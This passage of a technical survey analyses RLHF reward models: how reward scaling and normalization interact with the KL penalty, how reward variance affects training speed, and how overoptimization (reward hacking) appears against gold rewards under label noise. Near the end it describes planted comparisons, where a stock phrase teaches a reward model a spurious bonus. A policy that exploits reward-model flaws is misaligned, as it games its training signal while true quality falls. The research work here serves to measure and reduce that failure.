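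| Step | What it rescales | Does c still matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling the reward model once, before training | All scores, by one number | No |
| Whitening in PPO | Scores and KL penalty together | Yes, through their ratio |
| Standardization in GRPO | Each prompt's scores, but not the KL penalty | No |
| Adam | The whole gradient, separately for each parameter | Yes, if there is a KL penalty |

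Whitening divides a batch of numbers by its standard deviation. In PPO, the rewards being whitened already include the KL penalty, so the score and the penalty shrink or grow together. If whitening divides everything by 5, a score of 10 becomes 2 and a KL coefficient β of 1 becomes 0.2, so the best policy stays the same. Whitening the advantages (how much better each response did than expected) also leaves the balance between score and penalty unchanged, as does *REINFORCE++* (2025), which subtracts the KL penalty before normalizing over the batch.

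Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. Without a KL penalty, as in the earlier PPO runs with denoised reward models, doubling the scores doubles every gradient, and Adam cancels the change. With a penalty, only the reward's part of the gradient doubles. The penalty's part is zero at the first step, when the policy still matches its starting point, so the scale of the rewards starts to matter only as the policy moves away. Adam also adds a small constant to the divisor, which makes the cancellation imperfect for very small gradients.

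PPO also depends on reward scale in a way that the formula for the best policy leaves out. It trains a value network to predict reward, and a mismatch between the network's initial predictions and the actual rewards can disrupt learning. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) suggests that this mismatch is why reward scaling more than doubled average reward on three simulated robot tasks. In the summarization runs, the value network started as a copy of the reward model, so the two started on the same scale.

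### What GRPO leaves of the scores

GRPO gives response i the advantage

( rᵢ − group mean ) / ( group standard deviation )

and subtracts the KL penalty separately. Any factor shared by all responses to a prompt cancels, so a reward model can't strengthen its influence by inflating all its margins. But the method also erases real differences between prompts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both groups get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, although the first contains a clear preference and the second a near-tie. With only two responses per prompt, nothing survives except the sign of the margin, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

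In larger groups, normalization preserves the shape of the score distribution. Suppose 15 ordinary responses have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a sixteenth is an outlier. If the outlier scores 3, its advantage is 2.3. If it scores 10, its advantage is 3.6, and its advantage cannot exceed √15, or about 3.9, however high it scores. The inflated score does harm mostly by shrinking the differences between the other responses' advantages. A one-point difference in score between two ordinary responses becomes a difference of 0.83 in advantage when the outlier scores 3, but only 0.38 when it scores 10.

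A limit on each advantage doesn't limit where training ends. Return to the bad response with a starting probability of 0.001, and suppose it scores just 0.1 while all others score 0. At β = 0.05, exponential weighting gives it a final share of 0.7%. With very large groups and no clipping of updates, GRPO at the same β pushes its share towards 100%, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes a tiny lead look large. (With 16 responses per group, the bad response would turn up in only 1.6% of groups at first, so the rise could take a long time to begin.)

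If the tiny lead is an error in the reward model, the policy learns the error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) writes the reward as true quality plus noise and notes that standardization magnifies the noise on prompts where the responses hardly differ in true quality. In its experiment with a Bradley-Terry-style reward model, removing the division by the standard deviation raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 57.0% to 61.2%. For mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, removing it made little difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related lower bound on the noise in GRPO's gradient. The bound is inversely proportional to a prompt's reward variance.

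The problem can also arise when the reward accurately reflects divided opinion. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommender trained on the share of people who named each item. If only one of 40 people named anything the model suggested, standardization gives that suggestion the same advantage as one that all 40 people named. In one run, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. The paper calls this a worst case, since a run with a different model and a length control trained normally.

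*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, which drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The scale of the rewards and the choice of β then matter again.

### Reward variance and training speed

The exponential formula describes the end of training, but most runs stop long before that. How far a policy gets in a limited time depends on reward variance, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define for one prompt as

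Var( r(y) ), with y drawn from the policy

Reward variance is half the average squared margin between two responses drawn independently from the policy, so it measures the size of the margins the policy encounters. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin.

Language models turn internal numbers called logits into probabilities. In the simplest case, each complete response has its own logit, and raising the logit of response y changes the average reward at the rate

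π(y) × ( r(y) − average reward )

If all the likely responses score close to the average, these rates are all close to zero and training barely changes the policy. An unlikely response also has a low rate, even if its score is high. The bad response that scores 10, for example, has a rate of about 0.01 when its share is 0.1% and 2.5 when its share is 50%. A policy can therefore seem fine for a long time and then change quickly, and a short training run may end before that happens.

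Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a given amount, including the gold reward, is at least

constant × ( average reward variance )^(−1/3)

The average covers all training prompts, and the constant depends on the policy and the penalty weight, among other things. Halving all scores divides the variance by four and raises the bound by a factor of 1.6. Multiplying them by 0.001 raises the bound a hundredfold. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are also small, which rules out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly.

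The theorem guarantees that low reward variance makes training slow, but not that high variance makes it fast. *MMR1* (2025) guarantees a minimum expected improvement that grows in proportion to a prompt's reward variance, but this improvement is in the reward being optimized, which may not be the true one. High variance can also make training less stable. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that in long responses, this variance carries over to the advantages of early tokens and makes PPO more sensitive to clipping and the KL constraint.

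A policy can therefore learn slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model. If the reward model scores the four most likely responses 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 and 0, in the right order, the gradient is almost zero. The policy can learn quickly from a reward model that misorders nearly every pair of responses if that model scores one good response far above the rest. The theory assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and the comparison of learning speeds between reward models also assumes that the policy has a separate logit for every response.

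### Testing the theory

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against six reward models, with an existing reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five of these on ArmoRM's labels for different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts, which preserved the ranking of responses to each prompt. They put all the scores on a common scale before training the policy.

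| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| All from UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

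Training on the shrunken model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models outperformed training on the gold reward itself, whose variance was 0.256.

The equivalence between scale and penalty weight explains much of the shrunken model's failure. Multiplying a prompt's scores by 0.001 has the same effect as raising β on that prompt from 0.05 to 50, so the policy could hardly move on half of its prompts. GRPO would have cancelled the factor when dividing by the standard deviation, but these runs used RLOO, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows to be GRPO without that division, up to a constant. Razin and colleagues did try GRPO, but only with four public reward models, not the shrunken one. The experiment therefore shows that a correct ranking isn't enough for RLOO, but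 it gives less evidence about standard GRPO.

The next table gives the correlation between properties of the six reward models and the rise in reward after one epoch. The last column uses the average of variance and accuracy as the predictor.

| Experiment | Variance and proxy reward | Variance and gold reward | Variance plus accuracy and gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
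| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different initial fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

Reward variance predicts the rise in proxy reward well, but outside the main experiment it predicts the rise in gold reward only weakly. Even the high correlations are rough, because each row has only six reward models, one of them deliberately extreme. Similarly, among the public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the largest gains in gold reward.

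Accuracy mattered more in longer runs. With the learned reward models, the gold reward levelled off sooner than with the gold scores and sometimes fell. The more accurate models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. So a less accurate model with high variance can lead to a higher gold reward than a more accurate one after the same training time, but a lower gold reward at the same KL. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses also did poorly, although it was the most accurate of the five learned models on that dataset. Cleaning a fixed dataset mainly improves accuracy on the dataset's own responses, so it may help less with scoring the responses the policy writes.

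### Moderately accurate reward models

The idea that accuracy in a reward model can be harmful predates this theory. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models with PPO to answer factual questions. They used reward models from different stages of training, with accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. Chen and colleagues attributed this to overfitting by the most accurate reward models.

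The evidence for this is weak by current standards. The judges were three other reward models with accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly better than the best models under test. Reward models from different stages of training probably differed in score size as well as accuracy, and the paper doesn't describe any attempt to put their scores on the same scale. Chen and colleagues also stopped a run when its KL divergence passed a threshold, so larger scores could have ended some runs sooner.

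Razin and colleagues propose that reward variance explains such results, but this fits only part of Chen and colleagues' data. For relevance and completeness, the best reward model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, but for factuality its rewards were less variable.

Some researchers then tried to raise the variance directly. *ReDit* (2025) adds noise to discrete rewards. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the scores in each group to maximize their variance while keeping their order and average. This pushes most scores to the ends of the allowed range. If four equally likely responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted scores are 1, 1, 0.4 and 0. The variance rises from 0.035 to 0.18, but the gap between the second and third scores grows from 0.1 to 0.6 and becomes the largest.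 Yang and colleagues report faster training than with ordinary GRPO. Since GRPO cancels the increase in scale, the gain has to come from the change in the scores' relative spacing.

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reply that the source of the variance in rewards matters more than its size. Reward differences between good and bad responses help, but differences between equally good responses give the policy something irrelevant to optimize. When they asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, the reward model Skywork V1 gave the answer Novak Djokovic −1.3 and the answer Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles there that year. Jack Sock, who didn't win one, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

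Their remedy is to estimate how uncertain each score is, group responses whose scores are probably equivalent, and replace each score with its group's rank. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO at two penalty weights. The table shows the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, with raw scores and then with group ranks. Before this training, its accuracy was 47.2%.

| Reward model | β = 0.01, raw / grouped | β = 0.05, raw / grouped |
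|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 / 49.6 | 51.9 / 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 / 47.8 | 51.6 / 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 / 45.9 | 48.5 / 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 / 38.0 | 20.8 / 45.1 |

For GRM, grouping seems to add 6.4 points at the lower penalty weight. At the higher weight, the raw scores do almost as well as the grouped ones, so tuning β could also have produced most of the apparent benefit. For ArmoRM, the benefit is large at both weights. The drop for Skywork V2 comes from one of three runs, in which the policy began answering the example problems in its prompt instead of the real question. Across their three test sets, Viswanathan and colleagues found that grouping helped by more than one standard deviation in ten of 24 comparisons and never hurt by that much.

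### Does shrinkage survive normalization?

If low variance slows training, label smoothing and other losses that shrink margins might slow it too. Normalization removes most of this effect when it equalizes the average spread within prompts. The table shows how much each of three prompts contributes to the total variance, using the best margins under each loss and the earlier settings. Each prompt has two responses that the policy produces equally often. People split 60 to 40 on the first prompt, 90 to 10 on the second and 99 to 1 on the third, and random noise then flips a quarter of the labels.

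| Loss | Average reward variance | From 60/40 | From 90/10 | From 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.16 | 2% | 38% | 60% |
| Label smoothing | 0.04 | 2% | 39% | 59% |
| Ramp | 0.25 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| R³M | 1.00 | 15% | 38% | 47% |
| Robust DPO | 2.17 | 1% | 18% | 81% |

Smoothing cuts the variance to less than a quarter of its value under the plain loss, but divides it among the three prompts in almost the same proportions. After rescaling, the two reward models are nearly identical, so any difference between their policies at the same β is mostly a difference in optimization strength. The ramp loss and R³M do change the proportions, because they give the near-tie far more weight than its true margin warrants. Robust DPO concentrates the variance on the clearest preference. With only two responses per prompt, GRPO would give the three prompts equal weight under every loss.

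The answer changes if the developer divides by the spread of scores across all prompts, as Razin and colleagues did in their main experiments. That spread includes differences between prompts, which comparisons don't determine. If these differences have a variance of 0.5 under both losses, the normalized reward variance is 0.24 for the plain loss and 0.07 for smoothing, so smoothing would act like a stronger KL penalty even after normalization.

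Lower variance can also mean that cleaning worked. In the Gaussian example, cutting the error variance from 1 to 0.25 reduces the reward variance from 2 to 1.25 and raises the share of it that reflects real quality from 50% to 80%. Neither reward variance nor held-out accuracy is enough on its own to distinguish this improvement from the loss of a useful signal. Liu and colleagues stress in their statistical survey that a reward model also has to stay reliable on the responses that optimization steers the policy toward.

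## Overoptimization measured against a known true reward

Researchers can measure accuracy and reward variance before they train a policy, but reward hacking appears only afterwards, as a gap between the proxy reward and the true reward. To measure this gap, they need a true reward for every response that optimization produces, including many thousands that nobody has time to judge. They usually use the design described earlier, in which a large gold model supplies both the labels and the true reward. They can then add as many label errors as they need and see where the gold reward starts to fall as the KL divergence grows.

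But the gold model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues show one policy's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned the right answer, a sponge, which had a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. A policy that exploits a flaw shared by the proxy and gold models appears to improve, so these experiments probably understate reward hacking.

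### Reward hacking without label errors

The original experiment, from 2022, used models of the GPT-3 family. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, and the largest training set had 90,000 comparisons. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold reward over the starting policy:

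best-of-n: d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d (α − β log d)

A higher α makes the gold reward rise faster, and a higher β makes it turn down sooner. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

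The two methods aren't comparable at equal KL divergence, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain. Their gold rewards follow similar curves when plotted against proxy reward instead, though reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

The gold reward fell in this experiment even though every label was correct, so removing label errors can't eliminate overoptimization by itself. A finite set of comparisons doesn't cover most possible responses. The reward model has to extrapolate to those, and optimization finds the ones it scores too high.

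Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of the gap between proxy and gold reward. The first is selection on random errors in the scores, which they connect with α and which slows the rise in gold reward. The second is that the policy moves outside the range of responses the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They connect this second cause with β and expect it to explain most of the fall in gold reward. Cleaning the labels most obviously addresses the random errors.

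Larger proxies and more data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. At 2,000, the validation loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for chance. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons didn't raise the gold reward, but training for one pass over 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. Filtering a very small dataset could therefore do more harm than the errors it removes.

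Fresh labels on the policy's current responses might reduce the part of the gap that remains after cleaning. If α and β stay the same in every round, splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but left testing it to later work. In their runs, a KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn this may depend on the training settings.

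### Reversing a quarter of the labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with public models and added label noise. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the proxies had only 44 million. They trained the proxies on comparisons for 46,000 prompts, once with the gold model's labels and once with 25% of those labels reversed. They then ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples (a KL divergence of 8.4) and PPO for 3,000 steps.

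Coste and colleagues found that overoptimization in best-of-n sampling was clear when a quarter of the labels were reversed but hard to see when the labels were correct, although some individual reward models showed it even then. Similarly, in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the gold reward fell late in PPO training only when 30% of the labels were wrong.

Noise seems to make overoptimization worse, but it may only make the gold reward start falling earlier than it would have anyway. If α is 0.9 and β is 0.15 with clean labels, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 9, or about 22,000 samples, just beyond the range that Coste and colleagues tested. If noise lowers α to 0.6 and doesn't change β, the peak moves to a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples, and by 12,500 samples the gold reward has lost a fifth of its peak value. Fitting α and β separately for clean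 and noisy labels would show whether noise also increases β, the coefficient that lowers the gold reward as KL divergence grows.

The experiment also casts doubt on using validation loss to judge whether a reward model will resist overoptimization. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization. Among the reward models that Coste and colleagues trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss wasn't overoptimized, while others with lower losses were. A lower validation loss after cleaning is therefore not enough to show that a reward model is harder to exploit.

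### Combining five reward models

Coste and colleagues left the wrong labels in the data and changed how they used the scores. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each with different random starting weights in the output layer and a different order of examples. They then tried three ways of combining the five scores:

- The mean rule averages them.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest.
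- The variance penalty takes the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores.

Suppose all five models give a good response a 2. Four of them give a bad response a 1, but the fifth gives it a 9 by mistake. The bad response has the higher mean, 2.6 against 2, so it ranks first under the mean rule. Its worst-case score is only 1, and with λ = 0.5, the penalty for its variance of 10.2 lowers its score to −2.5. The good response scores 2 under both of these conservative rules, so it ranks first. If all five models had given the bad response a 9, it would have ranked first under all three rules.

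The conservative rules depend on the scale of the scores, which a robust loss can change. If the loss doubles every margin, it doubles the average difference between responses but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same balance. The worst-case rule also depends on each reward model's zero point, which comparisons don't fix. If one model scores every response to a prompt three points lower than the others do, the rule may follow only that model.

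The table summarizes how the methods behaved.

| Method | Best-of-n, correct labels | Best-of-n, 25% reversed | PPO, 25% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | Overoptimization in some models | Clear overoptimization | Needs a KL weight of 0.2 to prevent it |
| Mean | None seen | Overoptimization | Best result at a KL weight of 0.1 |
| Worst case | None seen | None seen | A KL weight of 0.01 prevents it |
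| Variance penalty | None seen | None seen | A KL weight of 0.01 prevents it |

In best-of-n, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than the average single model's with correct labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Most of the benefit seems to come from using several models, whichever rule combines their scores. With noisy labels, the mean rule's answer had a higher gold reward than a single model's on 57.8% of prompts, even though the mean rule overoptimized. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty did better than a single model on 58.3% and 58.2% of prompts, and these differences from the mean rule are within the margin of error.

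The choice of rule mattered more under PPO. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies trained on the noisy labels, the policy trained with the variance penalty beat those trained on single models 63.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the mean rule. The conservative rules reduced overoptimization without a KL penalty but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small one. Results were similar with 35% of labels reversed, and the ensembles stayed stable when PPO ran for 10,000 steps.

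A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large to prevent overoptimization, and this restricted the policy so much that it ended up worse. Policies trained on single models reached their highest final gold reward at a KL weight of 0.01, where overoptimization still occurred. The run with the least overoptimization therefore does not always produce the best policy, so a comparison of cleaning methods has to report how high the gold reward gets as well as whether it falls.

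Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed about the policy's responses during PPO. With correct labels, the disagreement started low and almost tripled when the policy maximized the mean score. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. This is fairly direct evidence of exploitation, because a policy that maximizes the mean moves towards responses that at least one model overrates. Exploitation happens with correct labels too, but noisy labels give the policy more disagreement to exploit from the start.

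The damage was easy to see in the output of a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy named the right airport and then repeated, sentence after sentence, that it was a major hub.

### How much data noise costs

If noise weakens the signal in each label, more labels should make up for it. Aouad and colleagues work out how much more reward a given number of comparisons can buy. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the limit on the KL divergence, and σ the standard deviation of gold rewards. Let p be the chance that any given response suits a new prompt. However the developer uses the data, the average gain in gold reward is at most

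σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The part with M follows from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The gold rewards are independent in this model, so the labels give no information about uncompared responses, and choosing one of those gains nothing on average. On average, no more than 2pM of the compared responses suit the new prompt. Perfect labels could at most identify the best of these, and the highest of N independent normal rewards exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average.

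The upper bound is the same for exact and noisy labels. It also holds for every robust loss and every filter, because the proof makes no assumption about how the developer trains the reward model. Cleaning can bring a policy closer to the bound but can't raise the bound. However, independent rewards are a strong assumption, since reward models are useful because they generalize from one response to similar ones. The parameter p represents that generalization, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset.

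Noise affects the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee. In their proof, they pick a set of responses, compare every pair once and rank the responses by share of wins. With 300,000 comparisons, the set contains 774 responses, and chance shifts each response's share by only about two percentage points. As the dataset grows, these errors average out, and the guaranteed gain approaches the same limit as with exact labels.

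With smaller datasets, making up for even a slight loss of reward to noise can take much more data, because the square root of a logarithm grows so slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, doubling it means raising M to the fourth power. If noise reduces the gain by 10%, a developer who could have managed with 10,000 clean comparisons needs about 87,000 noisy ones. For the same reason, a filter that drops a fifth of 300,000 comparisons lowers √(log M) by only about 1%, so it has to improve the remaining labels only slightly to make up for the loss. This holds if the comparisons it drops are no more informative than the rest, which isn't true of a filter that removes real minority votes.

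To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they sampled up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. The close fit mentioned earlier came from exact labels. They also tested noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the exact ones. With these, √(log M) still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation in the peak gold reward. For the smallest noisy reward model, log M without the square root fitted marginally better, so the data don't determine the exact curve.

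Larger datasets also had more prompts and more training steps. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, and each training step used 600, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and gave the reward model one training step, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and gave it 500 steps. Gao and colleagues' finding that repeated passes don't help suggests that training time isn't the main explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more prompts from the effect of more comparisons. The peaks also apply only if the developer knows the gold reward and can stop at the right n.

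The theory also implies that developers should set the KL budget by the amount of data. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), further optimization can't raise the ceiling, and it can do harm if the reward model is flawed. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this threshold by at most 2.3, which in best-of-n allows about ten times as many samples. The rule doesn't transfer directly to PPO. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues tested only an exponential reweighting of the 8,192 sampled responses, which limits the KL divergence to about 9. Coste and colleagues' PPO runs reached KL divergences above 150, and much of that divergence may have had little to do with reward.

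### Sampled labels and random flips

Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives for that pair's gold margin, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the exact ones. Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of their labels. These are quite different kinds of noise, so the percentages alone don't show which dataset is noisier. The table compares the Bradley-Terry labels with exact labels of which 33.6% were reversed at random.

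| Gold margin | Sampled labels that differ | Random flips that differ | Best margin, sampled | Best margin, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 33.6% | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 27% | 33.6% | 1 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 33.6% | 4 | 0.68 |

Sampled labels differ from the true ranking mostly on near-ties, where choosing the worse response loses little reward, and they are nearly always right when the difference is large. The size of each difference can also be estimated from many such labels, so the plain loss recovers the true margins. Random flips affect clear choices as often as close ones, and because the exact labels record only which response is better, the best margin is the same for every pair.

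In the terms used earlier, sampled labels represent split opinion and contain no errors, so Aouad and colleagues show that their formula holds when labelers disagree. The formula's upper bound also holds for random flips, because the proof requires only that the labels depend on the compared responses and independent chance. But the experiments didn't include random flips, so they don't show how quickly a real reward model recovers from them.

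The upper bound implies that a filter that turned the sampled labels into exact ones could not raise the best achievable gain. Gao and colleagues had also tried sampled labels but chose exact ones because they gave less noisy results.

### Two newer reward models tested against gold rewards

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, propose a method called GRM that tries to keep the reward model reliable on unfamiliar responses. It keeps the language model's word-predicting layer beside the new scoring layer and trains both at once. The loss is

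(1 − a) × (Bradley-Terry loss) + a × (text-generation loss)

where a sets the balance. The simplest text-generation loss rewards the model for assigning high probability to the preferred response. It discourages training from overwriting what the language model already knew, which should make individual wrong labels harder to memorize. With a gold model of 7 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues found that GRM reduced overoptimization under both best-of-n and PPO. They also report that it resisted label noise.

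Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, take a different route with a method called BNRM. It computes the score as a sum of factors:

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Each θ measures how strongly a response shows some feature, and each Φ is the weight of that feature across all responses. Neither can be negative. One feature is misplaced refusal, such as declining to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model learns a probability distribution for each θ and Φ instead of a single value, and a penalty favours explanations that use few features. This is meant to give a feature supported only by a few wrong labels a weight near zero.

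The noise tests measured only ranking accuracy. The table shows results for a 2-billion-parameter reward model trained on 40,000 comparisons, first with the original labels and then with 25% of them reversed.

| Method | Same dataset | HHH-Alignment | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 68.8 / 66.0 | 70.3 / 61.5 | 64.5 / 61.1 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 / 65.7 | 68.8 / 66.7 | 61.1 / 65.8 |
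| BNRM | 74.2 / 71.8 | 83.6 / 78.3 | 72.5 / 67.6 |

BNRM is the most accurate in every column, but it was already well ahead with the original labels. On the same dataset, the noise lowered BNRM's accuracy by 2.4 points and the plain loss's by 2.8. On RewardBench, BNRM's accuracy fell more. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because Duan and colleagues list a learning rate five times as high for BNRM as for the other methods, and their plain-loss scores for the original labels match those that Yang and colleagues had published on the same tests.

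Duan and colleagues plotted gold reward only for best-of-n, with up to 405 samples and apparently no added noise. The responses the plain reward model selected had the highest proxy reward and the lowest gold reward, while those BNRM selected had the highest gold reward. This is good evidence that BNRM resists overoptimization, but not that it does so by reducing the effect of wrong labels.

Duan and colleagues had no gold reward in their PPO experiments. They trained two 8-billion-parameter policies and tested them on eight benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score rose from 67.5 to 75.0, but almost all of the gain came from two benchmarks. One of them was TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the score rose from 32.6 to 72.0. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so it may mostly have changed how the model presents its answers.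 For the other policy, the paper reports that the average rose from 55.7 to 62.3, but the eight starting scores in its table average 62.1, which leaves almost no gain.

Judgements of the answers themselves were more favourable. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained Llama policy on 50% of Arena-Hard prompts and the original policy on 22%. On a sample of 50 prompts, two human experts preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the original 31% on average, though one expert's preference was narrower, at 52% to 42%. The experts compared the trained policy with the policy before PPO, so their preferences don't show whether BNRM produced a better policy than a plain reward model would have.

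### The missing curves for robust losses and filters

No published study appears to plot gold reward throughout optimization for robust DPO, R³M, symmetric losses or small-loss filters. Chowdhury and colleagues measured true reward under PPO for robust DPO and label smoothing, but reported it only for the finished policies. Yang and colleagues came closest to a gold-reward test of a robust loss by including label smoothing among the methods they compared with GRM. After training on 400,000 comparisons, label smoothing had an accuracy of 71.5% on held-out pairs from the training dataset, against 72.1% for the plain loss.

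Theory doesn't fill the gap for filters either. Pan and colleagues prove a bound on SelectiveRM's error against the true labels, but it covers only the examples that the filter keeps, not those it drops or the new responses that a policy writes during optimization.

Most tests of robust losses on language models have used their DPO form, but DPO is also prone to overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven penalty weights. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. With loose penalties, the policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass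 over the data.

These policies' accuracy at ranking held-out pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of their summaries. Better held-out accuracy, the usual evidence for a robust loss, may therefore be weak evidence of how good the finished policy is. Rafailov and colleagues also found that IPO, a loss that pulls every margin towards a fixed target, was less prone to overoptimization than DPO. But SLiC, which stops increasing a margin once it is large enough, behaved much like DPO.

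The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Other reward models could rank the same answers, so testing robust losses and filters under best-of-n would mostly require training and running small reward models. PPO would need new runs for each reward model, with random flips and sampled labels tested separately. If a method raised the gold reward under best-of-n but lowered it under PPO at the same KL divergence, it would most likely have corrected the ranking of answers but distorted the margins between their scores.

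## Systematic errors and planted comparisons that survive cleaning

Most experiments with a known true reward add errors by reversing labels at random, and cleaning methods are best at finding errors of that kind. Random errors conflict with the labels on similar comparisons, so a filter can find them by their high loss. Other errors follow a rule. Labellers may pick the longer response or the one that flatters the user, or somebody may plant comparisons whose preferred response always contains a certain phrase. These labels are consistent with each other, so the reward model can learn the rule. Once it has, the correct labels that break the rule have the highest loss.

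### A phrase in 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a stock phrase appears in 1,000 of a dataset's 100,000 comparisons, each time in only one of the two responses. The phrase adds nothing, so careful labellers would prefer the response that contains it about half the time. But in this dataset it appears in the preferred response 900 times and in the rejected one 100 times. If the responses are otherwise equally good, a reward model trained with the plain loss learns to raise a response's score by the log-odds, log(900/100) or about 2.2, when the phrase is added, although the correct increase is zero.

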